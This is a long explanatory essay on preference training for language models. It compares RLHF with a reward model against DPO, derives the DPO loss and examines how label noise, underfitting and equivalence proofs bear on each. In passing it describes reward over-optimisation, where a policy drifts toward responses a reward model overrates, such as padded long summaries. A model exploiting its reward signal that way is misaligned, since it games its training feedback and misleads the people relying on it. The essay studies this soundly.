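# Reward models as a buffer for noisy human feedback: what is lost when training drops them

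## Training a language model on human comparisons, with and without a reward model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. Developers first train the network on very large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone, safety and politeness rarely come down to one correct response to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore also collect human comparisons, and the best-known way of training on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

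Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In an example Liu and colleagues give from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second.

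Training on human comparisons began outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. All three teams first fitted a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then used its scores for training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,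 introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Developers have widely used preference training both with and without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as one of three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into a product, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

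### Why compare rather than score

Asking people to compare two answers avoids most of the calibration problems of asking for a mark out of ten. Two people may give the same answer a seven and a five, and one person may grow stricter over an afternoon. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers at the same time.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured the difference in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities. Others saw the same items in pairs and only picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons to mark both groups in the same way. Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For city distances,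 the error rate was 17% with comparison and 46% with scoring, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. Apparently people do not compare two things by scoring each and then looking at which score is higher, since the two groups should then have done about equally well.

The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging prose, at 29% against 31%. (Taglines have no correct ranking, so "error" there means disagreement between participants.) A comparison also yields only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for that. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that thumbs-up ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that comparisons work best for ordering items already known to be close contenders. The case for comparisons is therefore decent but not overwhelming,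 and part of their appeal is that the mathematics is simple.

### From comparisons to a reward

A label records which response won and leaves out by how much. To get a number from it, researchers assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

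P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

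This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, a property that DPO depends on.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r. To build one, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the human labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

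L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.31.

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. After training, they shifted the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero, which they could do because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

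### Reward minus a penalty

The second stage trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The aim is a policy whose responses earn high reward without straying too far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E is over responses sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the model produced by training on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

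The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. At β = 0.1, each extra nat of divergence must raise the expected reward by at least 0.1 to be worthwhile. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away if that increases reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here. A reward model is an estimate from limited data, and a policy that moves far enough from those responses can produce bad ones that score well.

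Because a response is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective through the sampling step. They instead use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected, while limiting the size of each update. Fitting the reward model and then running this loop is called two-stage RLHF.

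### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it analytically. The steps below follow Rafailov and colleagues, with the algebra filled in from Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

Fix one prompt. Writing out the KL term and dividing everything by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a quantity called the partition function, a sum over every possible response:

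Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Adding and subtracting log Z(x) inside the average, and gathering terms, gives

minimise KL( π ‖ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ) − log Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the expression on the right of the bars sum to 1, so it is a proper probability distribution. The last term does not involve π and has no effect on which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy for the reward r, written π_r, must be

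π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. This result predates DPO. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

Rafailov and colleagues read the equation the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

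r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

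Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute for a given text. Putting the policy in training in place of π_r, and asking again that the human labels be as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This quantity is the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Researchers dispute whether the shared mathematics makes the two pipelines equivalent in practice.

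For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the chosen response is now about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, the policy and reference model were the same, so the margin was 0, the predicted chance was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

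The odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150, but the predicted preference has risen only from 50% to 62%. Reaching 95% at this β would take a shift of about 29 nats, so a single label can keep moving the policy for a long time if training continues.

Rafailov and colleagues show that each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of β times σ(−margin). σ(−margin) is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the worked pair, and it grows towards 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. In their experiments, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the margin, a fall of 1 nat for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one would also give the worked pair's margin of 0.5. Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower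 both probabilities, the rejected one further.

### What happens to one human label

In two-stage RLHF, the label on the South African pair at first changes only the reward model's parameters. The reward model has to fit this label together with thousands of others, using whatever features of the text predict them. For this pair, those features might be accuracy, length, or the polite advice to check a recent source, and one label isn't enough to determine which. Later the policy writes its own answers, perhaps to quite different questions, and the reward model scores them. The two original responses may never appear again. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, so every score the policy received there was the reward model's extrapolation.

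In DPO, the same label changes the policy directly, making the tokens of the Ramaphosa answer more probable relative to those of the Zuma answer after that prompt. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that PPO trains on data generated by the current policy, whereas DPO trains on static pairs generated beforehand, so the policy generates nothing during DPO training. The label still affects answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all, but no separate model scores the policy's new answers to those prompts.

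DPO takes much less compute and engineering work than training with a reward model. It doesn't require fitting a reward model or slow sampling during training, and a developer can run it with ordinary supervised-learning tools.

### Online DPO and best-of-N

Two other procedures mix these parts differently, and both are useful for working out which part does what.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but collects new data during training. In each round, the current policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of a pair, and a DPO step on that pair updates the policy. In the version that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the judge is another language model, because asking people at every step would cost too much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The judge can also be a reward model,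 which reintroduces the component that DPO removed, now as a labeller. The loss does not have to change, because DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) observes.

Best-of-N keeps the reward model but skips policy training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) stresses that the reward model then acts only when the language model is in use. Rafailov and colleagues ran best-of-N as a baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of the reinforcement learning. In their dialogue experiment, the gains levelled off at around 128 responses, and generating that many to deliver one is too expensive for most products.

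### What "noise" covers

Human labelers often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Strictly, label noise means labels that differ from the judgment they should record, and the flip rate ε is the share of labels that are reversed. Used loosely, "noise" covers at least five different things, which need different remedies.

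Slips are the simplest kind of noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model does not account for them, because its predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, and tired people still sometimes click the wrong button when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are right by chance. Slips unrelated to the content of the responses average out, given enough labels.

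Errors caused by a lack of expertise are harder to average out. A person who cannot check a proof or a medical claim may well prefer a fluent wrong answer, a problem that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as confidence bias. These errors are most common on hard prompts, and ten people without the relevant knowledge can all make the same one, so adding more such people does not help. The textbook suggests fact-checking and expert labels.

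People can label a near-tie differently without anyone making an error. If one response is better by a reward of only 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 55–45 split, so some labels for the "worse" response are expected. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side, or say that they could not compare the clips, which kept the pair out of the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, called a non-attitude, in which the person has no preference at all, as with two routine greetings, and answers only because the task requires it.

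Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. For example, longer answers look more helpful, and a group's standards can drift over the months of a project. More data makes this worse in a sense, because a model fitted to a million labels that favour length will reproduce that bias more exactly than one fitted to a thousand. This applies to explicit and implicit rewards, because both fit the same likelihood to the same labels.

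Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and the annotators disagreed about which was better, though neither side was mistaken. A single reward function cannot express this kind of disagreement. If 60% of people want the long answer and 40% the short one, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would fit to a pair that everybody found nearly equal. Telling the two cases apart requires more than a majority vote, such as a record of how strongly each person felt. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined were originally released with the individual votes already merged.

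## The view that a reward model filters noise and extends human judgments

Slips and near-ties in human labels ought to cancel out over many labels. A common view is that fitting a reward model filters out this noise, and that the fitted model then extends the human judgments to responses nobody has labelled. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write that an explicit reward model can learn general preferences and apply them to unfamiliar data, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels in the training data". They describe DPO as highly sensitive to noise, because the policy overfits to its preference pairs.

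The two papers cited for the smoothing claim seem to be about handling new prompts and responses, not smoothing. Li and Xu's *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2023) compares ways of training a policy on prompts and responses outside the preference data. Jia's paper is on out-of-distribution preference learning, that is, on prompts and responses unlike those in training. Both are relevant to extending human judgments, but a reward model that performs well on new prompts could still have learned many of the mistakes in its labels.

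*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats noise as a problem for reward models too. It lists differences in annotators' expertise as a source of noisy data, and suggests filtering, selecting or synthesising data. There would be less need for this if reward models removed noise on their own. A second survey, also titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), collects noise-corrected DPO losses and ways to clean the dataset, none of which requires returning to two-stage RLHF.

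So the view has to rest more on its arguments than on these citations. It makes four claims, each of which could be true without the others: fitting one function to many comparisons averages out errors, a loosely fitted reward model keeps the policy near the reference model, a reward model can score responses no person has seen, and developers can test a reward model before training a policy on it.

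### Averaging out errors

Suppose that people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that slips reverse a share ε of the labels, whatever the responses contain. A recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the person preferred A and the label is correct, or the person preferred B and the label is reversed. Adding the two gives

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

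If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the result is 0.68. The preference for A looks weaker, but A still ranks first, and the order stays the same for any p as long as ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that they reverse the order.

Flips still shrink the reward gap. When they lower a preference from 0.8 to 0.68, the gap under the Bradley–Terry model falls by nearly half, from 1.39 to 0.75. They also make the majority harder to detect. An 80% majority needs about 7 labels to be two standard errors from a tie, whereas a 68% majority needs about 27.

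Nobody collects 27 labels for each pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, so that they could get through as many comparisons as possible. The averaging therefore has to happen across pairs. Imagine 1,000 pairs in which one summary contains an invented fact and the other doesn't, with the same p and ε as above. About 680 labels will favour the accurate summary, give or take 15, so a network that can detect invented facts will almost certainly learn to score them lower, even though nothing in the data shows which labels were slips. The slips average out only if the network learns the general pattern. A network large enough to memorise each pair could fit the slips as well.

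Stiennon and colleagues found some practical support for this. They tried leaving out labels that the labellers had marked as less confident, and workers who often disagreed with the researchers, but neither helped. The less confident labels were less useful, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. This is what one would expect if most errors cancel and each extra label adds a little information.

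They also measured agreement when several people labelled the same pair. Two labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label out of three matched the researchers' label 77% of the time. If three labellers were each right 72% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). Voting therefore improved agreement by 5 percentage points, a little over half of the 9 points expected with independent errors.

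One possible reason is that labellers' errors are correlated. Some pairs are hard for everybody, so if two labellers misread a confusing post, the third may well misread it too. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

The researchers were also fallible, and this may matter more. They agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If everyone errs independently, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect labeller would have agreed with them on only 84% of pairs. A labeller who agreed with the researchers 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, and a vote of three such labellers would agree with the researchers 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, so the researchers' errors could account for nearly all of the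 shortfall. This calculation is rough, since the 73% has a margin of error of 4 points and comes from a different subset of comparisons. Mistakes that labellers and researchers shared would also not show up in any of these numbers. After the researchers had discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of their disagreement could be corrected.

Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged over its labels but also lost some of the signal, and on balance it was no more reliable than one of the people who had supplied the labels. If two labellers agree 72% of the time, a scorer that always sided with the majority would agree with a single new label between 72% and 83% of the time, depending on how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A perfect filter should do at least as well as one person, and probably better. The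 reward model, trained on all their data, only began to approach the accuracy of a single human, and doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points.

Averaging does not remove systematic bias. The formula assumes that the flip rate ε is the same for every pair, but it often isn't. Suppose ε is 0.6 for pairs with a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy correct one. If informed people would prefer the correct answer 80% of the time, the labels will favour it only 44% of the time (0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8). The average flip rate over the whole dataset could still be 0.2, which looks harmless.

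The main objection to the pooling claim, though, is that DPO pools as well. It minimises the same logistic loss on the same labels, and its policy shares parameters across pairs, as a reward model does. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as an ordinary problem of predicting which of two responses to a prompt wins. They apply standard results to show that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor, minimising this loss recovers the majority's choice on every pair. The result also covers noisy labels, because randomly flipping labels with a probability below one half doesn't change the majority's choice.

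This is a fairly weak guarantee about the policy. It means that training has raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's above its value in the reference model. Both probabilities may still have fallen, and Wills and colleagues note that the measure does not establish that the policy writes better answers.

DPO's predictor is also restricted, because it expresses every preference as a difference between two scores. For any three responses, the gap from first to third must therefore equal the gap from first to second plus the gap from second to third. Randomly flipped labels break this rule. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and 10% of the labels are reversed at random. The gaps implied by the labels shrink from 2 to about 1.42 each, which add up to 2.83, but the gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05. No set of scores can match all three figures, however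 large the network. An explicit reward model has the same difficulty, because it also predicts preferences from score differences.

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it in either pipeline. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adjusts the DPO loss for a known rate of random flips and notes that the same adjustment works for training a reward model. Pooling is therefore a good reason to expect preference training to survive random errors, but it doesn't imply that a reward model will survive them better than DPO. Experiments that flip labels on purpose test more directly whether it does.

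### An imperfect fit as a safeguard

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that two-stage RLHF benefits because the reward model underfits its labels. This might be a real difference between the two pipelines.

Consider a pair with a single label. The chosen response has won one comparison out of one, so its observed win rate is 100%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. The loss reflects this: it is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling for as long as the gap grows. For the two responses in a pair, the formula for the best policy gives

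π(y⁻|x)/π(y⁺|x) = [π_ref(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] · exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]/β)

As the gap goes to infinity, the right-hand side and the probability of the rejected response both go to zero, whatever the value of β. Making β a hundred times larger only means that the gap has to be a hundred times larger for the same effect. The loss doesn't limit the gap, so the KL penalty no longer constrains the policy on this pair.

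A few more labels don't reliably fix this. If the true preference is 0.8, three labels will all favour the preferred response 51% of the time, and the observed win rate is again 100%. If a pair's only label is a mistake, DPO pushes the probability of the better response towards zero just as hard as it would have pushed that of the worse one.

In theory, two-stage RLHF has the same problem as DPO, because a reward model that fitted the single label perfectly would also have an infinite gap. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the best-fitting reward is finite, even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, developers regularise reward models and stop training them early (Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass over the data), so the gaps stay finite. If training stops with a gap of 2, then at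 β = 1 the best policy leaves the rejected response with 14% of its former odds against the chosen one. Azar and colleagues call this underfitting crucial to keeping the policy close to the reference model, and say that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model.

The size of this effect is open to doubt. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, a modest reward gap of 2 between two responses shifts their odds by a factor of e⁴⁰ in the optimal policy, so finite rewards can't restrain the policy much. PPO presumably keeps the policy near the reference model largely because it stops long before it reaches the optimum.

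Azar and colleagues' experiments are also very small. The main one uses three possible actions instead of text, and its dataset holds one label for each of the three pairs: the first action beats the second and the third, and the second beats the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all its probability on the first action for every regularisation strength (β) they tried. In another experiment, an action that never won a comparison ended up with a probability of zero. These results confirm that β can fail to constrain the policy. But the experiments compare DPO with IPO, their own modified direct loss, which sets a finite target for the margin between the two responses. They trained no reward model, so they did not test the claim that an underfitted one protects the policy.

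Later papers have repeated the claim. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues when it says that removing the learned reward removes an important source of regularisation "in practice". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes the evidence for overfitting more exactly, as a synthetic bandit experiment, which is a toy problem with a handful of fixed choices.

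DPO users can get a similar safeguard by stopping training early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model is still slightly more convenient, because a developer can first decide how closely to fit the labels, by watching accuracy on held-out pairs, and then try several values of β without refitting them. In DPO, fitting the labels and moving the policy are the same process, so stopping early limits both.

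It isn't obvious that underfitting is good, and a post on the Alignment Forum, *direct preference optimization in one minute*, lists having no reward model to underfit as an advantage of DPO. A network that underfits its labels hasn't learned some of the labeling errors, but it also hasn't learned some real preferences, perhaps the rare and subtle ones. Underfitting helps only if it leaves out more noise than real preference. That is most plausible when each pair has a single label, as in most preference datasets, so underfitting is still the best argument that the two pipelines handle noise differently.

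### Scoring responses that nobody has labelled

A reward model can score another response with some computing time and no human time. Stiennon and colleagues' roughly 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. In each of the team's PPO runs, the reward model then scored a million new summaries, or about 15 for every human comparison. Reinforcement learning could also use new prompts, because it needs no human-written summaries. The team had about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries good enough for supervised training, but used a larger set of about 288,000 posts for reinforcement learning.

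*Policy Optimization in RLHF* separates these two kinds of extension by comparing three methods. DPO trains the policy only on the responses in the preference data. The second method uses a reward model to score the policy's own responses to the same prompts, and the third also adds prompts without preference labels. The comparison uses synthetic contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation and makes one choice, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how much a language model would benefit. According to Xiao and colleagues, the paper's error analysis finds that training a policy only on the original preference data makes generalisation errors worse.

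A reward model is attractive when labels are noisy because its rankings are consistent. Where human labels split 68 to 32, a reward model that has learned the majority's preference ranks the pair the same way every time. If its ranking is right, the policy trains on far cleaner feedback than people could have given directly. There is also some evidence that a reward model's rankings carry over to other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

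But a million scores contain no new human information, because they all derive from the original comparisons and what the network had already learned about language. If 65,000 labels have taught a reward model that long summaries are good, it will apply that rule to every new summary it scores. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates, which is how over-optimisation begins.

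*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes DPO's weaker performance against its own reward-model method to DPO's inability to explore new responses and its heavy dependence on dataset quality. In the same experiments, however, DPO did better than standard PPO, which had drifted towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Extending human judgments to new responses therefore helped there only when the training method kept the policy to responses that the reward model could score properly. Plain offline DPO cannot extend human labels in this way, and online DPO can do so only by using a judge.

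### Testing the reward model before using it

A reward model exists before any policy has trained on it, so developers can examine it first and throw it away if it is bad. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons. They then tested it on summaries that they had altered in known ways:

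| Test of the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | Reward model | Separate human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a summary higher after a labeller's small improvement | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Same, when the improvement made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Scores the original above a copy with people's roles swapped | 97.2% | not given |

The first and last rows suggest that the reward model had learned something about content, not just length. The middle row shows that it favoured length more than the human evaluators did, so fitting it had either picked up a bias from the training labels or exaggerated one. Researchers who find this bias can collect more pairs in which the shorter summary is better, or subtract a length penalty from the reward, before the policy learns to pad its summaries. Lambert's Interconnects article *Why reward models are key for alignment* more broadly presents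 reward models as a new way to audit the strengths and faults of language models without the messiness of prompting them.

Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble. They train the models on the same comparisons with different seeds, or on different samples of the data, and then use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. When the scores for a response differ widely, none of them is well supported, and the developer can ask a person to judge the response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* lists ensembles, data augmentation and robust training among the methods that have reduced over-optimisation. An ensemble evens out random differences between training runs, but it can't remove mistakes in the labels, because all the models learned from the same labels.

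Tests on prepared pairs are also limited, because they cover only the faults someone thought to look for, in responses that already existed. A policy in training produces new responses. To find out how far an earlier reward model could be optimized against, Stiennon and colleagues had to train policies on it and ask people to compare the results.

Most of these tests would also work on DPO. Anyone with a DPO-trained policy and its reference model can calculate the implicit rewards of an edited summary and the original, and check which is higher. A developer could also train several DPO policies and average their implicit rewards. But with DPO, a developer can run the tests only after training the policy, and how much that matters depends on how much compute retraining takes. DPO takes little compute compared with PPO, so a developer who finds a length bias in the finished policy can fix the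 data and retrain. Finding such a fault beforehand was worth much more to Stiennon and colleagues, because their reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

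## The view that dropping the reward model loses nothing

Two-stage RLHF and DPO start from the same human labels. If a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in those labels, a method that trains on the labels directly should be able to do at least as well. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give a careful version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They don't accept its practical conclusion, which makes their paper useful for examining the argument's assumptions.

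### A reward model cannot add information

The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It applies to any chain in which each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it:

people's preferences → labels → reward model → policy

In a chain of processing steps, no step can add information about the starting point. A reward model therefore holds at most as much information about people's preferences as the labels it learned from, and a policy trained on its scores holds at most as much as the reward model. DPO removes the reward model step, where some of that information could be lost.

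Scoring fresh responses during reinforcement learning adds no human information either. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling is unnecessary in principle, because with unlimited computing power one could compute the best policy directly from the reward function.

All this is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, partly because the chain leaves out pretraining. A reward model's starting network already contains a lot of information about good writing. If the policy starts from the same network, this gives neither pipeline an advantage. But developers can also bring in new information by building the reward model from a larger language model or training it on extra comparisons. Swamy and colleagues note that the best-performing reward models have often trained on more varied data than DPO runs use.

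The inequality is also compatible with reward models filtering noise. A tally of 18 votes to 9 leaves out the order in which people voted, which doesn't affect the result. Similarly, a reward model could discard many mistakes in the feedback and keep everything useful. The inequality implies only that a good enough direct method could discard them too.

A more serious limitation is that information can be present but hard to use. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where the printed numbers already determine the solution, so filling in a few more squares adds no information but makes the puzzle much easier. A reward model's scores might help a policy in a similar way. Whether they do depends on the training algorithm, which the inequality doesn't cover.

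### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the two pipelines produce exactly the same policy. In the simplest version, which has no reference model and sets β to 1, the policy maximises its expected reward plus its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over responses.

Both pipelines begin by fitting scores to the labels with the same logistic loss. The score is the reward model's output r(x, y) in two-stage RLHF, and the response's log-probability under the policy, log π(y|x), in direct training. The argument depends on the assumption that every score function the reward model can represent is the log-probability of some available policy, and vice versa. Both pipelines then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward r̂ and the directly trained policy π̂ satisfy r̂(x,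 y) = log π̂(y|x).

Two-stage RLHF still has to train a policy on r̂. Substituting log π̂ for r̂ in the objective gives

E[r̂(x, y)] + entropy of π = E[log π̂(y|x) − log π(y|x)] = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

where the averages are over responses from π. This reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π̂. Reinforcement learning has taken a longer route to the policy that direct training had already found.

Nothing in the proof requires the labels to be correct, plentiful or varied. If 30% of them are wrong, both pipelines absorb the errors in exactly the same way. This is a much stronger result than the information argument, and a direct challenge to the idea that a reward model is a better buffer against noise. It also depends on much stronger assumptions:

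| Assumption | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| The reward model and the policy can represent the same score functions | Developers often start both from the same network, but not always; InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy 175 billion |
| Both fits use the same labels and the same likelihood | Reward models often train on extra data |
| Every stage of training reaches its exact optimum | Developers stop early |
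| The optimum is unique | A finite dataset leaves the scores of most possible responses undetermined |
| With a reference model, the policy class contains the best of all policies, both for the DPO loss and for the same loss without the reference model | Nobody can check this for a large neural network |

The last assumption is necessary because DPO's score is a log-ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the log-ratios a policy class can express are not generally the same functions as the log-probabilities it can express. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the policy class is large enough for both.

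They assume uniqueness for simplicity, and say that the argument otherwise applies to whole sets of solutions. It does, but the conclusion is then weaker. Suppose that a thousand different score functions fit the labels equally well. The theorem then shows that the same thousand are available to both pipelines, but not which one each pipeline ends up with. The functions may agree on every labelled response and differ greatly on the rest, so which one a pipeline ends up with could matter a great deal.

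In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, training through a reward model the same size as the policy still produced better summaries than training without one. Their explanation is that good reward functions are simpler to learn than good policies. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail in ordinary training.

### What happens when one of the models is too weak

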